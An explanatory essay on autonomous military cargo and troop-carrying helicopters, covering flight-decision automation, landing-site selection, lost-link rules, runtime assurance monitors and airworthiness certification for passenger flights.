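Commercial drones already work at these heights. Since 2024, a Nepali operator has used heavy-lift drones from the Chinese company DJI to carry supplies to the upper camps on Everest and bring rubbish down. Tibetan Review also reports that DJI's EV50 delivery drone reached 8,861 metres above the mountain's northern slope, about 12 metres higher than the summit. The report gives no payload for that flight, so the record height does not show how much the EV50 could carry to a high post. The Everest deliveries are not military flights, although the United States has designated DJI a Chinese military entity.

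## Deciding which flight decisions the aircraft makes

An unmanned aircraft that can lift its load to the ridge still has to get there without a crew. Before take-off, the crew of a crewed helicopter inspects the aircraft, reads the forecast and works out whether the engines can hold a hover at the far end with that day's load. The pilots start the engines from cold, test the controls and radios, and ask air traffic control for permission to leave. In flight they navigate, watch the fuel and engine gauges, look out for wires and other aircraft, and change the route when something blocks it. Near the post they talk to the troops, judge the landing zone and pick a way out in case the landing goes wrong, while a crew chief looks out of the side to check the ground below. After unloading, the crew repeats much of this on the way home, then shuts down the aircraft and reports any faults to the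 mechanics.

Engineers who automate helicopters warn that some of these duties are easy to overlook. In *Mission Underway To Expand Testing of Autonomous RUC-60 Black Hawk* (Thurber, 2026), Lyle Chamberlain, chief technology officer of Near Earth Autonomy, says that removing the pilot means re-evaluating the entire operation, starting with how the aircraft gets out of the hangar. FlightGlobal gives the example of troops who guide a crew in with radio calls, coloured smoke, infrared strobes or hand signals. An approver can list the crew's duties and write beside each one the software function or person that will take it over, so that a blank shows a duty nobody will perform.

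### The helicopters under test

Airbus is developing the MQ-72C for the US Marines' Aerial Logistics Connector programme from the UH-72B Lakota, a military version of its H145 helicopter. Hivemind, flight software from the American company Shield AI, does the pilot's job. Seapower's *Airbus and Shield AI Accomplish First Autonomous Aerial Logistics Connector Helicopter Flight* (2025) reported Hivemind's first flight on an H145, which the two companies announced in August 2025. On a second flight that September, Hivemind was the only mission software in use and handled take-off, navigation and landing, according to ExecutiveBiz.

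Airbus then demonstrated the aircraft to the US Army in Huntsville, Alabama, in early October 2026, as Defense Daily's *Airbus Demos Unmanned Lakota For Army* reports. TechRadar's *'Autonomously commanded from up to 70 miles away'* describes five flights in which the helicopter hovered, made complex turns and flew a standard airport circuit. A safety pilot stayed aboard but never had to take control, according to Airbus's programme director, Jaysen Yochim. The aircraft is not yet finished as a cargo carrier, because Airbus expects to fit its front loading doors only in 2029 or 2030.

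Near Earth's RUC-60 is an older Black Hawk, the UH-60L, fitted with a conversion kit. The company's Captain software makes the flight decisions, and an autopilot from Moog works the controls. AIN's *Near Earth Autonomy’s RUC-60 Black Hawk Avoids Obstacles in Autonomous Test* (2026) reports that one of the company's own Black Hawks flew automatically from take-off to landing in Tullahoma, Tennessee, in July 2025. In 2026 the RUC-60 flew cross-country and landed at unprepared sites. On 19 November it followed the terrain at 300 feet (91 metres), steered around obstacles, and held position when ordered to from more than 45 nautical miles (83 km) away. Two safety pilots monitored those flights without intervening. The Army is funding the kit, but Near Earth ran the exercise independently. The company expects to fly with nobody aboard in late 2027 or 2028.

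The company reports 11,000 autonomous flights totalling 3,000 hours on 60 aircraft types. That is an average of about 16 minutes a flight, so the total is weak evidence for long sorties in a loaded Black Hawk. AVweb's *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* gives the planned payload as up to 8,000 pounds (3,630 kg), but Near Earth Autonomy lists a target of 5,000 pounds (2,270 kg) per load.

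Sikorsky's MATRIX differs from Near Earth's system mainly in how the software reaches the controls. According to FlightGlobal, Sikorsky adds an extra flight computer and fly-by-wire controls, which carry commands as electrical signals instead of through mechanical linkages. Near Earth's conversion works through an autopilot and appears to change less of the original helicopter. That could make it cheaper to install, but its controls can also fail in different ways, so evidence from one system does not transfer to the other. MATRIX has been flying for longer. A Black Hawk fitted with it made its first fully autonomous flight in 2022, and the Army has since accepted a newer one for testing that Defense Daily's *Army Accepts First Optionally-Piloted Black Hawk* describes as rigorous.

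Safety pilots make these tests safer, but they also do tasks that the software does not. At Tullahoma they kept in touch with air traffic control, one of the duties on the checklist. Their record of not intervening shows that the software coped with the conditions it met on the days and routes the test team chose.

### Accepting the task and planning the route

Suppose one of these helicopters flies the ridge sortie. The post uses a handheld device to request water and batteries. Software can compare the load with the aircraft's limits, calculate the fuel and check whether the engines can hold a hover at the pad's elevation. The tasking authority still decides whether to accept the risk, based on how much water the platoon has left and what else needs flying that night.

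The MQ-72C follows a flight plan from a human operator, and its software handles changes along the way, whereas MATRIX generates the whole plan from the operator's goals. A supervisor who did not draw the route has to check it. Besides the route on a map, she needs the lowest height above ground, the fuel remaining at each turn, and the stretches where the aircraft will probably have no link.

On one of the Huntsville flights, testers added a no-fly zone after take-off and the MQ-72C planned its own route around it. This is useful evidence that the aircraft can replan, but it does not test detection, because no sensor can see a no-fly zone. Someone has to define the zone and send its boundary to the aircraft over a working link. The supervisor should also limit the detours that the software may take without approval, because a route that avoids friendly artillery could comply with the no-fly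 rule but cross an international border, with disastrous results.

Yochim said that within the past year operators had commanded the aircraft from up to 70 miles (113 km) away through SpaceX's Starlink satellites. He did not say that the Alabama flights were controlled from that distance. Distance matters little for a satellite link, because the signal travels to orbit and back wherever the supervisor is. An approver for the ridge route should ask how much of the sky is unobstructed for the aircraft's antenna at the valley floor, and what happens when someone jams the link.

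### Avoiding terrain and traffic

Both helicopters detect obstacles with lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and measures how long each takes to come back. The computer uses these measurements to build a three-dimensional picture, then discards any possible path that would hit something. AIN describes Near Earth's video of the November exercise, in which white dots mark a line of trees, a red path runs into them and a green path climbs over them. The MQ-72C has one lidar facing forward, one facing backward, and a camera in the nose.

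Sensor range limits how fast the aircraft can safely fly. To stop before an obstacle, it needs to detect it at a distance of at least

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t the time the system takes to react and a the rate at which it can slow down. With a two-second reaction and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a helicopter at 120 knots needs almost 1,100 metres. At 60 knots it needs 300. If its lidar picks up a thin cable at 500 metres, the aircraft can stop in time at the lower speed but not at the higher one. It may have room to climb instead, but a heavy aircraft in thin air climbs slowly. This is why Near Earth's addition of a long-range lidar matters, and why the range to ask for is the range against wires, which return far less light than trees.

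The supervisor still sets the minimum height. Flying lower hides the aircraft from radar and gunners, but it leaves less time to react and means more time without a radio link.

Other aircraft are a harder problem because they move. The U.S. Air Force's *Developer, AF aerial systems conduct flight test together* reports that a drone in a Near Earth test detected a TRV-150 cargo drone and avoided it on two successive flights. That is a start, but a test with two small drones on a test range does not show that a Black Hawk could avoid attack helicopters in the same valley. Flying an airport circuit does not show this either, because an aircraft can follow the circuit without detecting other traffic. Until software can both detect traffic and talk to controllers by voice, a person on the ground has to do the radio work that the safety pilots did at Tullahoma.

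### Choosing a landing spot

US Navy and Marine pilots judge an unprepared landing zone with the SWEEP checklist: size, slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification* (Costello, Jewell and Xu, 2020) compares software from Aurora Flight Sciences with that checklist over 21 flights of a UH-1 helicopter. The flights took place between December 2017 and May 2018 for the Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System (AACUS) programme. Near Earth's chief executive, Sanjiv Singh, told Inside Unmanned Systems that his company worked on the same helicopter. The paper's results are old, but they include the failures, which company announcements seldom do.

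The software used lidar to scan each site from about 200 feet. It looked for a circle 10 metres in radius, with another 10 metres clear all round and a slope under three degrees, although the helicopter can tolerate six. It rejected ground near anything taller than 11 inches (28 cm). It estimated the wind by comparing the control inputs with the aircraft's track over the ground, and planned an escape route before each approach. The flights did not test the elevation and power checks, which matter most at a high post, where the air is thin.

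The aircraft made 33 autonomous landings without a safety problem at Quantico, Virginia, where testers arranged the obstacles. When somebody drove a golf cart into the landing zone, the software broke off the approach. The team then took the helicopter to a Marine exercise at Twentynine Palms, in the California desert, where nobody had cleared the brush. Costello and colleagues count 46 more autonomous landings there, though their flight-by-flight table adds up to 47.

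The desert flights also exposed the software's limits. On the first flight it accepted only two of four landing zones, and the safety pilot thought the helicopter could have landed in one it rejected. Marines on a dirt runway marked where they wanted the aircraft with sandbags, which is standard practice. The software classed the sandbags as obstacles and picked another spot. On another flight Marines needed water, but the software could not find a place to land among the bushes, so the safety pilot landed by hand. A human pilot would have known that the rotor wash would blow many of the smaller plants aside.

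None of these choices was dangerous in itself, but senior naval officers agreed unanimously that the system could not make decisions now reserved for qualified pilots, and Costello and colleagues judged it unsuitable for the mission. That seems right for a supply run, because an aircraft that avoids landing as a precaution does not help a platoon without water.

The clean safety record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If future landings resemble these 79 and each is independent of the others, a system that fails on 3.7 per cent of landings, or about one in 27, would still have a one-in-twenty chance of completing 79 without a failure. The count also leaves out the landings that the safety pilot took over, some of which were presumably the hardest.

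Newer research tries to rely less on a single image when choosing a landing site. *Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026) describes a four-rotor drone with a downward-facing depth camera. For each frame, the software estimates how suitable each patch of ground is, then combines these estimates over time into a confidence map. It rejects any patch smaller than the aircraft's footprint, however suitable the ground looks.

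A simplified example shows why repeated looks help. Suppose the camera reports "flat" for 80 per cent of good patches and 20 per cent of bad ones. Each "flat" report then multiplies the odds that the patch is good by four, and three in a row turn even odds into 64 to 1. But this works only if the errors are independent. If snow covers a hole, every frame will show the same smooth surface, and each wrong report will raise the software's estimate of the odds that the patch is good.

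*NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) explains that many recent systems measure slope and roughness and rule out areas with people, vehicles, water or vegetation. They typically produce a score or a map of safe areas, without any wider account of the scene. A score cannot show, for example, that sandbags mark a place to land.

Shield AI's *Airbus and Lakota Connector partners successfully execute fourth autonomous flight test period* (2026) reports that, in tests the partners announced in March 2026, an H145 with the MQ-72C's systems evaluated a landing zone, detected obstacles and diverted to another site when necessary. The company does not give the number of zones, false alarms or missed obstacles. Near Earth lists landing-zone evaluation as part of the RUC-60's "target configuration", so a buyer should check that the delivered kit includes it. For either aircraft, an approver needs to know how often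 the software accepts bad ground and how often it refuses good ground. Tighter limits usually reduce the first error but increase the second.

The supervisor or the troops should still choose the general area, because they know where the enemy can see and which field has mines. The software can then pick the exact spot within it.

### Talking to troops and breaking off

Software can read a structured message from a handheld device much more reliably than it can interpret a wave or purple smoke. The simplest arrangement is therefore to have a soldier at the post use the device to send the location, confirm that the pad is clear and keep an abort button ready. This works only if the unit has a charged, working device and has trained with it. Otherwise, the supervisor has to take the soldiers' radio call and translate it into commands, which requires working links to both the soldiers and the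 aircraft.

The decision to abort can be split the same way. The software should abort on its own for physical hazards, such as a vehicle entering the zone, because the aircraft could finish the last few metres of its descent before the supervisor received a warning and replied. A supervisor watching several aircraft may take even longer. People often have to make the decision when the reason is tactical, such as gunfire from the next hill. On a flight delivering water, many people can reasonably be given the power to abort, since a needless abort wastes only time and fuel. The radio message still needs protection against forgery, or the enemy could use it to stop deliveries repeatedly.

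The aircraft must also be able to fly the escape route it plans. On one AACUS flight, the helicopter strayed outside its escape route because the planner had not properly accounted for how the aircraft handles. It escaped safely over open ground, but the same error between two rock walls could cause a crash.

Engine failure leaves the least time to act. A helicopter that loses its engines can still land by autorotation, in which air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning as the aircraft descends. The pilot has to lower the blade pitch almost at once and then time a single flare near the ground. Skyryse (2026), an American company that sells flight-control software, claims the first automated landing of this kind. Because this is the company's own claim about a different system, an approver should ask for the same demonstration from Captain, Hivemind or MATRIX before accepting that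 it can handle an engine failure.

### What a cargo flight does when the link fails

When the aircraft loses its link to the supervisor, everything described so far that depends on the supervisor stops. The aircraft must then follow a rule that someone has chosen before take-off. The realistic choices are to continue the mission, hold in the air, return to the depot, land at once, or ditch, which means deliberately ending the flight where a crash should hurt nobody.

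| Choice | In a valley | Near troops | Under jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Good if a ridge blocks the signal only for a known stretch | Delivers the load, but nobody can warn the aircraft that the pad is occupied or the unit has moved | May carry the aircraft out of the jammed area; needs navigation without satellites |
| Hold | The link will not come back if rock is the cause; a hover may take more power than a heavy aircraft has | Noise gives away the position | Keeps the aircraft within the jammer's reach |
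| Return | Retraces a route the aircraft has just flown; the post goes without | Takes the risk away from the pad | Fails if false signals move the depot's apparent position |
| Land | Flat ground is scarce and recovery difficult | Troops may be able to secure the aircraft, if it does not land on them | Limits how far a navigation error can grow; may hand the cargo to the enemy |
| Ditch | Keeps the wreck off villages and roads, but loses everything | Acceptable only at a point well away from them | A last resort, and unreliable if the aircraft has lost its position |

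A single lost-link rule for the whole flight will usually be wrong somewhere on the route. If a ridge blocks the control link for forty seconds on every trip to an outpost, an aircraft set to return after thirty seconds without a link will never deliver its water. The planner should map where the link normally drops, have the aircraft continue through those gaps, and set a different response for unexpected losses.

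For the ridge, the orders might allow the aircraft to continue through the two known gaps in the link. If the link is still down a minute after the second gap, the aircraft goes back to a holding point at the mouth of the valley, waits five minutes and then returns to the depot. It lands without the supervisor only if a soldier at the pad has confirmed by direct radio that the pad is clear. The aircraft needs enough fuel for all of this. If it has 20 minutes of fuel and is eight minutes from the depot, it can hold for at most 12 minutes, with no reserve for a headwind.

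A lost-link rule to "land" can mean different things on different aircraft. The US Navy's MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, flies to a preplanned point after losing its link and lands there without evaluating the site, according to Costello and colleagues. Another aircraft might check the ground first. Near Earth says that the RUC-60 does not depend on a continuous link. In the November exercise, the aircraft obeyed an order to hold, which showed that it responds to commands over a working link. Testing the company's claim would require cutting the link without warning at several points on the route.

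An aircraft that is being jammed may be able to detect where the interference comes from. L3Harris (2026), an American defence company, reports a flight in July 2026 in which unmanned aircraft detected electromagnetic threats and Hivemind rerouted the aircraft following behind through a safe zone. That was an electronic-warfare test on a different airframe. If cargo helicopters gain this ability, "continue" will become a better choice under jamming than it is now, at least for an aircraft with enough fuel for the detour.

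### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance allows an aircraft to use complex flight software without engineers having to trust it completely. A simple monitor, small enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, tracks the aircraft throughout the flight. The monitor passes on the software's commands while they stay within safe limits, and a simple backup controller takes over if a command would break a limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, meaning that the complex software can propose actions but can carry them out only if the monitor allows it.

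The backup does not have to be as good as the software it replaces. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes a recovery system, which only prevents a particular harm such as a collision, from a reversionary system, which hands control to a simpler controller that can also finish the mission. On the ridge flight, a recovery system might pull the helicopter up before it hits a slope, while a reversionary system could fly it home along a stored route.

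The hard part is deciding when to step in. If the monitor waits until the aircraft reaches the limit, it is too late, because a heavy machine cannot stop or turn at once. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, solve this by repeatedly predicting what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now. In slightly simplified notation, their safety measure is

S(x) = min { b(x_T), min h(x_t) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T }

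Here x is the aircraft's present state and x_t is the state it would reach after t seconds under the backup. The function h is positive while the aircraft is inside its limits, and b is positive once the backup has brought it to a condition it can safely maintain. If S is not negative, the backup can still keep the aircraft within its limits and bring it to such a condition. As S approaches zero, the system gradually blends the backup's commands into the pilot's to avoid an abrupt transfer of control.

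The design was tested on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot tried to break the limits, which included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a virtual fence and a range of 0.2 to 4 g. The system passed all 14 test points. It kept the aircraft inside the altitude limits and the fence. The g-force overshot its limit by only fractions of a g, because the aircraft responds slightly after the command.

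This is good evidence that the mechanism works on a real aircraft. It is less informative about a cargo helicopter, since the limits were lines that the engineers had drawn in open sky, and a slope or a cable has to come from a sensor that may miss it. The backup also has to suit the place. On the F-16 it was a level 180-degree turn, whose radius is

R = v² / (g tan φ)

where φ is the angle of bank. At 120 knots and 30 degrees of bank, R is about 670 metres, so turning round takes a valley more than 1.3 kilometres wide. At 60 knots, about 340 metres is enough. A monitor that relies on this turn has to slow the aircraft or turn it back before the walls close in. A helicopter can stop and hover instead, but only if it has the power to hover at that weight and height, and a heavily loaded one near its ceiling may not.

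Costello and Xu (2020) propose a similar approach for landing. The pilots' checks become limits within which the software may decide for itself, and if it reaches a limit, it reverts to known behaviour. An approver can then certify what the aircraft will not do, which is easier than listing everything it might do.

There must also be evidence that the monitor itself works, and *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes an example. NASA flew monitors on drones at its Langley Research Center to warn of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team supplied a proof that the monitors' code was correct, and tests showing that it would not crash or use unbounded time and memory. Those monitors only raised alerts. Ancel (2024) describes other NASA flights in which onboard functions commanded the aircraft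 to manoeuvre away from hazards.

Autonodyne (2026), an American software company, reports that its Sentinel product did all the safety-critical validation when the company's autonomy software flew two Navy drones in March 2026. Someone outside the company should verify Sentinel, because the company could build the same misunderstanding of how the aircraft behaves into both products.

An aircraft can also be lost even when its monitor works perfectly. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such systems check local safety, such as the next possible collision, and not whether the mission remains feasible. A helicopter might avoid every cloud and cliff on its way up the valley but not have enough fuel left to reach any pad. For cargo flights, the monitor should therefore also check that at least one safe landing place remains within reach.

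### How failures appear to the people watching

A bad landing zone can look safe on the supervisor's screen. The AACUS display used green for ground the software had found safe, and grey for ground where it had detected no object but lacked the data to rule out a large one. That distinction is worth keeping, because if a display shows both in green, the supervisor will approve ground that the sensor has barely scanned. The opposite failure, rejecting safe ground, is easier to notice because the aircraft circles or waves off over a field that the troops can see is clear. The troops may then be tempted to expose themselves to enemy fire by going out to drag away bushes.

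Dust can cause a false wave-off if the lidar registers the cloud as a solid object, as the AACUS team feared it would. In the desert, the system had no trouble in near-brownout conditions, and on one flight it landed in what the safety pilot considered full brownout. This is encouraging, but one full-brownout landing in sand does not establish how well the lidar performs in blowing snow. The supervisor may be unable to help in dust or snow because her camera picture turns white at the same moment, though she can order a climb if the escape route is still clear.

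A spoofed position is more dangerous because the aircraft's symbol keeps moving smoothly along the planned line while the aircraft itself drifts towards the valley wall. An inertial unit can expose the difference, but it has errors of its own. A constant acceleration error produces a position error of half that acceleration times the time squared, so an error of 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by about two metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. A monitor that compares the satellite and inertial positions has to tolerate that much disagreement, so an attacker who shifts the false position slowly may go undetected. The aircraft can also compare the ground that the lidar sees with the stored terrain, a check that radio signals cannot corrupt.

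That check depends on the map, and maps go out of date. A landslide changes a slope, engineers string a cable across the valley, or the platoon moves its pad behind a different wall. Lidar may detect the cable in time if the aircraft is flying slowly enough, but no sensor will reveal that friendly artillery now fires through the route or that the enemy has taken the old pad. The aircraft receives these updates only if somebody sends them, and if the link is lost for long, it flies on information from before take-off. The planner should therefore set an expiry time for the pad's location and the no-fly zones, after which the aircraft turns back unless someone has confirmed them.

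## Approving an aircraft to carry troops

The engineer who approves the ridge aircraft for water runs has to protect only people outside it, meaning the troops at the pad and anyone who lives along the valley. If it crashes on an empty hillside, the army loses the aircraft and a night's supplies, but the same crash may well kill a soldier in the cabin. *Tailoring an Airworthiness Document to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a Virginia Tech thesis on adapting the US military's airworthiness handbook, notes that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and many other agencies analysed the risk that unmanned aircraft pose to people and property outside them. That approach is reasonable for cargo flights, but it omits the risk to passengers.

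### How much one passenger changes the risk

A rough calculation shows the size of the gap. All the figures in it are illustrative.

Deaths on the ground per flight hour = C × A × D

Deaths on board per flight hour = C × n × p

C is the number of crashes per flight hour, A is the area a crash destroys, D is the population density below, n is the number of people on board, and p is the chance that a crash kills a given person on board.

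Suppose the aircraft crashes once in 10,000 hours, each crash destroys 200 square metres, and the country below has 10 people per square kilometre. If everyone in the crash area dies, the expected rate is 2 deaths on the ground per 10 million hours. If the aircraft carries one passenger and half of crashes are fatal to him, the expected rate on board is 1 death per 20,000 hours, 250 times the rate on the ground. With a squad of eight, it is 1 death per 2,500 hours.

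A more reliable aircraft is safer for everybody, but the passenger's risk remains 250 times the ground risk because the crash rate affects both equally. To make the passenger's risk as small as the ground risk in this example, the aircraft could crash only once in 2.5 million hours, a rate that crewed military helicopters do not come close to achieving. A force therefore cannot reuse the risk figure it accepted for people below and has to decide separately how much risk to its passengers it will tolerate.

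The ratio is much smaller near the pad. If ten soldiers are standing in the hectare around the landing spot, the local density is 1,000 people per square kilometre, and a crash there is only 2.5 times as likely to kill a given passenger as to kill somebody on the ground. Crashes tend to happen during take-off and landing, so the average density along the route understates the danger to troops waiting at the pad.

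### The written rules

NPFC's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014), the US military handbook better known as MIL-HDBK-516C, allows engineers to set aside some risks to aircrew when none are aboard. Once an unmanned aircraft carries aircrew or passengers, however, it has to meet the same certification requirements as a manned one. The handbook applies its requirements for passenger aircraft to "any aircraft which may carry personnel", including patients and special mission personnel, so a programme office cannot avoid the requirements by calling passengers an occasional load. The contents list of US Military's *MIL-HDBK-516 Revision C* (2014), the same handbook, puts passenger safety in section 18 and cargo and payload safety in section 20, and evidence for one does not satisfy the other.

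The handbook is guidance and "cannot be cited as a requirement". Its criteria take effect through the certification basis that an authority adopts for a particular design. *AWB–004A*, an older bulletin from the USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness, defines this basis as the approved criteria, standards, methods of compliance and exemptions for a specific aircraft system. Under the Center's *AWB–516*, the Air Force's Technical Airworthiness Authority approves the basis and issues type certificates and flight releases. Anyone checking a passenger approval should read the exemptions first, because a cargo aircraft could properly be exempt from every rule about seats and exits, and that exemption must be withdrawn before anyone boards.

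The US Air Force published MIL-HDBK-516D on 29 May 2026, according to *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, a post by lesliehenry1 on the website of the consultancy Dayton Aerospace. The new edition separates the checks an aircraft needs before flight testing from those it needs before operations, which suits a programme that tests with dummies before carrying soldiers. An approver should confirm the passenger wording in 516D before relying on the 2014 text.

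Under 516C, an alteration that the FAA has not approved may invalidate all of an aircraft's FAA certifications. A civil helicopter converted to fly without a pilot, such as a Robinson R66 or an Airbus H145, therefore does not automatically qualify under the civil certificate of the version that carries passengers.

NATO's main code is a worse fit. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019), the text behind the STANAG 4671 agreement, covers only fixed-wing aircraft and leaves the type of operation to other approvals. It also excludes "non-deterministic flight", in which nobody has set the flight profile beforehand or the crew cannot predict what the aircraft will do. Software that chooses the landing spot could easily fall under that exclusion.

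Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) says in *Certified Category UAS* that the third edition of STANAG 4671 assumes throughout that nobody is on board, and that reversing this assumption is impractical. For an aircraft with crew or passengers, DASA would expect a crewed-aircraft code, with additions for the remote station, the link and other features specific to unmanned flight.

DASA's guidance omits or relaxes some safety requirements on the assumption that the cabin is empty. It drops the requirement for an emergency locator transmitter, since there would be no survivors to find, and a requirement on electromagnetic effects that protects occupants. It also turns the rule on PVC wiring into a recommendation, although burning PVC gives off hydrogen chloride, which forms an acid that attacks the eyes and lungs. An unmanned aircraft that complies with the guidance could therefore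 still fill its cabin with this gas in an electrical fire.

Other codes for unmanned aircraft cover even less. NATO's *Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2014) applies to fixed-wing aircraft of up to 150 kilograms. NATO's *Draft STANAG 4738*, for light aircraft that take off vertically, is meant to require only the minimum evidence needed to show an acceptable level of airworthiness. That approach is fair for a simple cargo drone but a poor starting point for a passenger aircraft. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Design and Construction of Large Fixed Wing Unmanned Aircraft* (2022), a civil standard, excludes aircraft that carry passengers or crew.

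None of these texts is a ready-made code for an unmanned helicopter carrying troops. The closest is DASA's approach of adding to a code for crewed aircraft, but the approving authority has to write the additions. Civil regulators have gone somewhat further. The European Union's drone regulation, 2019/947, puts unmanned flights that carry people in its "certified" category, which has the strictest requirements. In October 2023, China's aviation authority granted a type certificate to the EH216-S, a pilotless two-seater made by EHang. Neither step covers military flights, but together they show that regulators can handle pilotless passenger flight through ordinary certification.

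### From a stated use to a limited approval

"Carry troops" is too vague to approve. DASA asks for the configuration, role and operating environment. For a converted medium helicopter bringing soldiers down from a ridge, the request might read: "Collect up to eight seated, uninjured soldiers with packs from the ridge pad, by day or night, in winds below 25 knots, with no known enemy within rifle range." Each phrase sets a limit, so carrying a stretcher or a ninth soldier, or flying in stronger winds, would need another approval.

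The hazard list then has to start on the ground. Soldiers may approach a running helicopter in the dark with no crew chief to steer them away from the tail rotor. They may shift the centre of gravity by sitting where they like, leave a rifle loose on the floor, or prop a door open with a pack. Departure may be the most dangerous moment, because the aircraft could lift off with someone half inside. It needs a positive signal that everyone is seated, which a timer cannot provide. The lost-link rules from the cargo flights also need rewriting, because ditching the aircraft to protect people below is no longer acceptable.

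Carrying passengers raises the severity of hazards already identified for the empty aircraft. DoD Directive 5030.61, the US airworthiness policy, refers to a system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which puts any hazard that can cause death in its top severity category. The crash of a cheap, empty drone may belong in a lower category. If the programme office copies its old hazard table into the application to carry troops, the table will understate the severity of those hazards.

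To set a tolerable failure rate, the authority might decide, for example, that a soldier's chance of dying on one flight must not exceed 1 in 100,000. If half of crashes are fatal, the aircraft may crash no more than once in 50,000 flights. A limit per flight suits short hops better than a limit per hour, because most of the danger comes during takeoff and landing. Engineers then divide the allowed crash rate among the engines, the gearbox, the software, the sensors and everything else that could cause a crash.

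Flight records alone cannot prove a crash rate that low. A fleet would have to complete about 150,000 flights without a crash to show it with 95 per cent confidence. One helicopter making ten flights a day would take 41 years to do that. Near Earth Autonomy's 11,000 autonomous flights, even if all had been crash-free and on one type of helicopter, would rule out only crash rates above about 1 in 3,700.

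So the authority has to combine several kinds of evidence. A Black Hawk's engines, gearbox and blades have flown millions of hours with crews aboard. Testers can deliberately cut the link, blind a sensor or fail a computer, thousands of times in simulation and sometimes in the air. They can also use instrumented dummies to measure what a hard landing does to a spine. But the crewed record can understate the risk of unmanned flight, because it counts only the failures that pilots did not catch. If a pilot feels an odd vibration and lands early, no crash is recorded, whereas an unmanned aircraft without a sensor for that vibration may fly on until the gearbox breaks. DASA warns about the loss of the pilot's eyes and sense of vibration in its guidance on weapons and other stores, and the warning applies equally to carrying troops.

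The approval should cover only what the evidence supports. It should specify the software version, the seats, the number of passengers, the wind and height limits and the kinds of landing site, and it should expire. According to DASA, STANAG 4671 already requires operating restrictions wherever a special military need reduces the safety margin. A commander may still decide that a particular mission justifies exceeding the limits, but he is then accepting a risk and should not describe the aircraft as approved for that mission.

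### The optionally piloted Black Hawks

Sikorsky's optionally piloted UH-60A is the furthest along of the helicopters large enough to carry a squad. FlightGlobal reports that the company has flown it since 2021. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) then hired Sikorsky to put the same technology on a newer, Army-owned UH-60M, which became the UH-60MX.

Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Completes Integration of MATRIX Autonomy Suite* (2026) announced in March that Sikorsky had flight-tested and delivered the UH-60MX. Weitering's *U.S. Army Receives First Optionally Piloted Black Hawk* (2026) describes the aircraft as the testbed for an Army autonomy programme called SAFE and shows a Sikorsky operator controlling it from a tablet during flight tests. In DefenseScoop's *Army receives first optionally-piloted Black Hawk helicopter* (2026), the Army calls the technology "a reliable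 system, ready for formal military evaluation", although that evaluation is what would show whether the system is reliable. The US Army's announcement (2026) gives the safer description, that the aircraft is at the start of a testing phase.

Lockheed Martin executive Rich Benton spoke of qualifying "pilot‑supported autonomy", which suggests that the near-term goal is to help pilots. An approver should not read the phrase as a plan for pilotless troop flights. FlightGlobal also describes the system as an option for flying with a reduced crew or none.

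A cockpit is an advantage in an aircraft meant to carry troops, because the Army could remove the pilots gradually. It could fly a squad with two pilots monitoring the software, later with one, and with none only after it knew from the logs how often the pilots had to step in. Until then, the passengers would have a human backup while the approving authority collected evidence from actual troop flights, including boarding and unloading.

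Sikorsky's U-Hawk has no cockpit, so a safety pilot cannot sit at the controls. The first passengers would depend entirely on the software and the remote operator. The company unveiled the aircraft in October 2025 as an older Black Hawk with clamshell doors in the nose and cargo space where the pilots sat. Sikorsky presented it mainly as a carrier of cargo, ground robots and missiles. An authority could gather much of the evidence for carrying troops on a UH-60MX instead, but it would still have to establish how the U-Hawk's new nose changes the way it flies and what happens to the cabin in a crash. Until then, military plans should not count on the U-Hawk to carry troops.

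Smaller unmanned aircraft have already carried a single casualty or a stand-in for one. The British T-400 carried a mannequin, and the Ukrainian drone lifted out a wounded soldier. Neither flight tested a squad boarding in the dark, and none of the announcements cited so far about the UH-60A, UH-60MX, MQ-72C or RUC-60 describes troops riding without a pilot.

### Insertion, extraction and recovery

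Insertion and extraction missions put people on board at different times. An insertion carries troops towards the danger and flies home empty, so they are already over the landing zone if it turns out to be bad. An extraction flies out empty, so the most that can be lost on the riskiest approach is the aircraft. The helicopter then has to wait on the ground while people run to it, and its software needs a count of how many are coming. A pilot who expects eight people and has counted seven will wait for the last one or ask where he is, while software that takes off on a timer may leave him behind.

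In personnel recovery, the aircraft also has to find the right person. Rescue forces normally use personal details that the missing airman recorded beforehand to check that the voice on the radio is his, because an enemy with a captured radio could otherwise lure a helicopter into an ambush. Software can compare a code word, but it is much harder for it to recognise that an airman is giving correct answers under duress, so the supervisor should keep that judgement.

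The US Navy has used an unmanned boat, rather than an aircraft, to rescue aircrew. The Straits Times' *Drone rescue highlights US Navy’s autonomous push*, an AFP report, describes the rescue of two Army aviators on 8 June 2026, after their Apache helicopter went down off Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump said that Iran had shot them down. A remote operator steered a seven-metre Corsair surface vessel to pick them up and take them to another location, where a helicopter collected them. The operation took two hours. *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the Navy had sent the vessel to the region in March.

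The rescue is good evidence that a distant operator can use an unmanned vehicle to reach people in the water and carry them to safety, but it is little evidence that the same can be done by air. A boat still floats with its passengers aboard if its engine stops. An unmanned aircraft would have had to hover over the swell and lift the aviators by hoist, and even with the boat, a helicopter completed the rescue.

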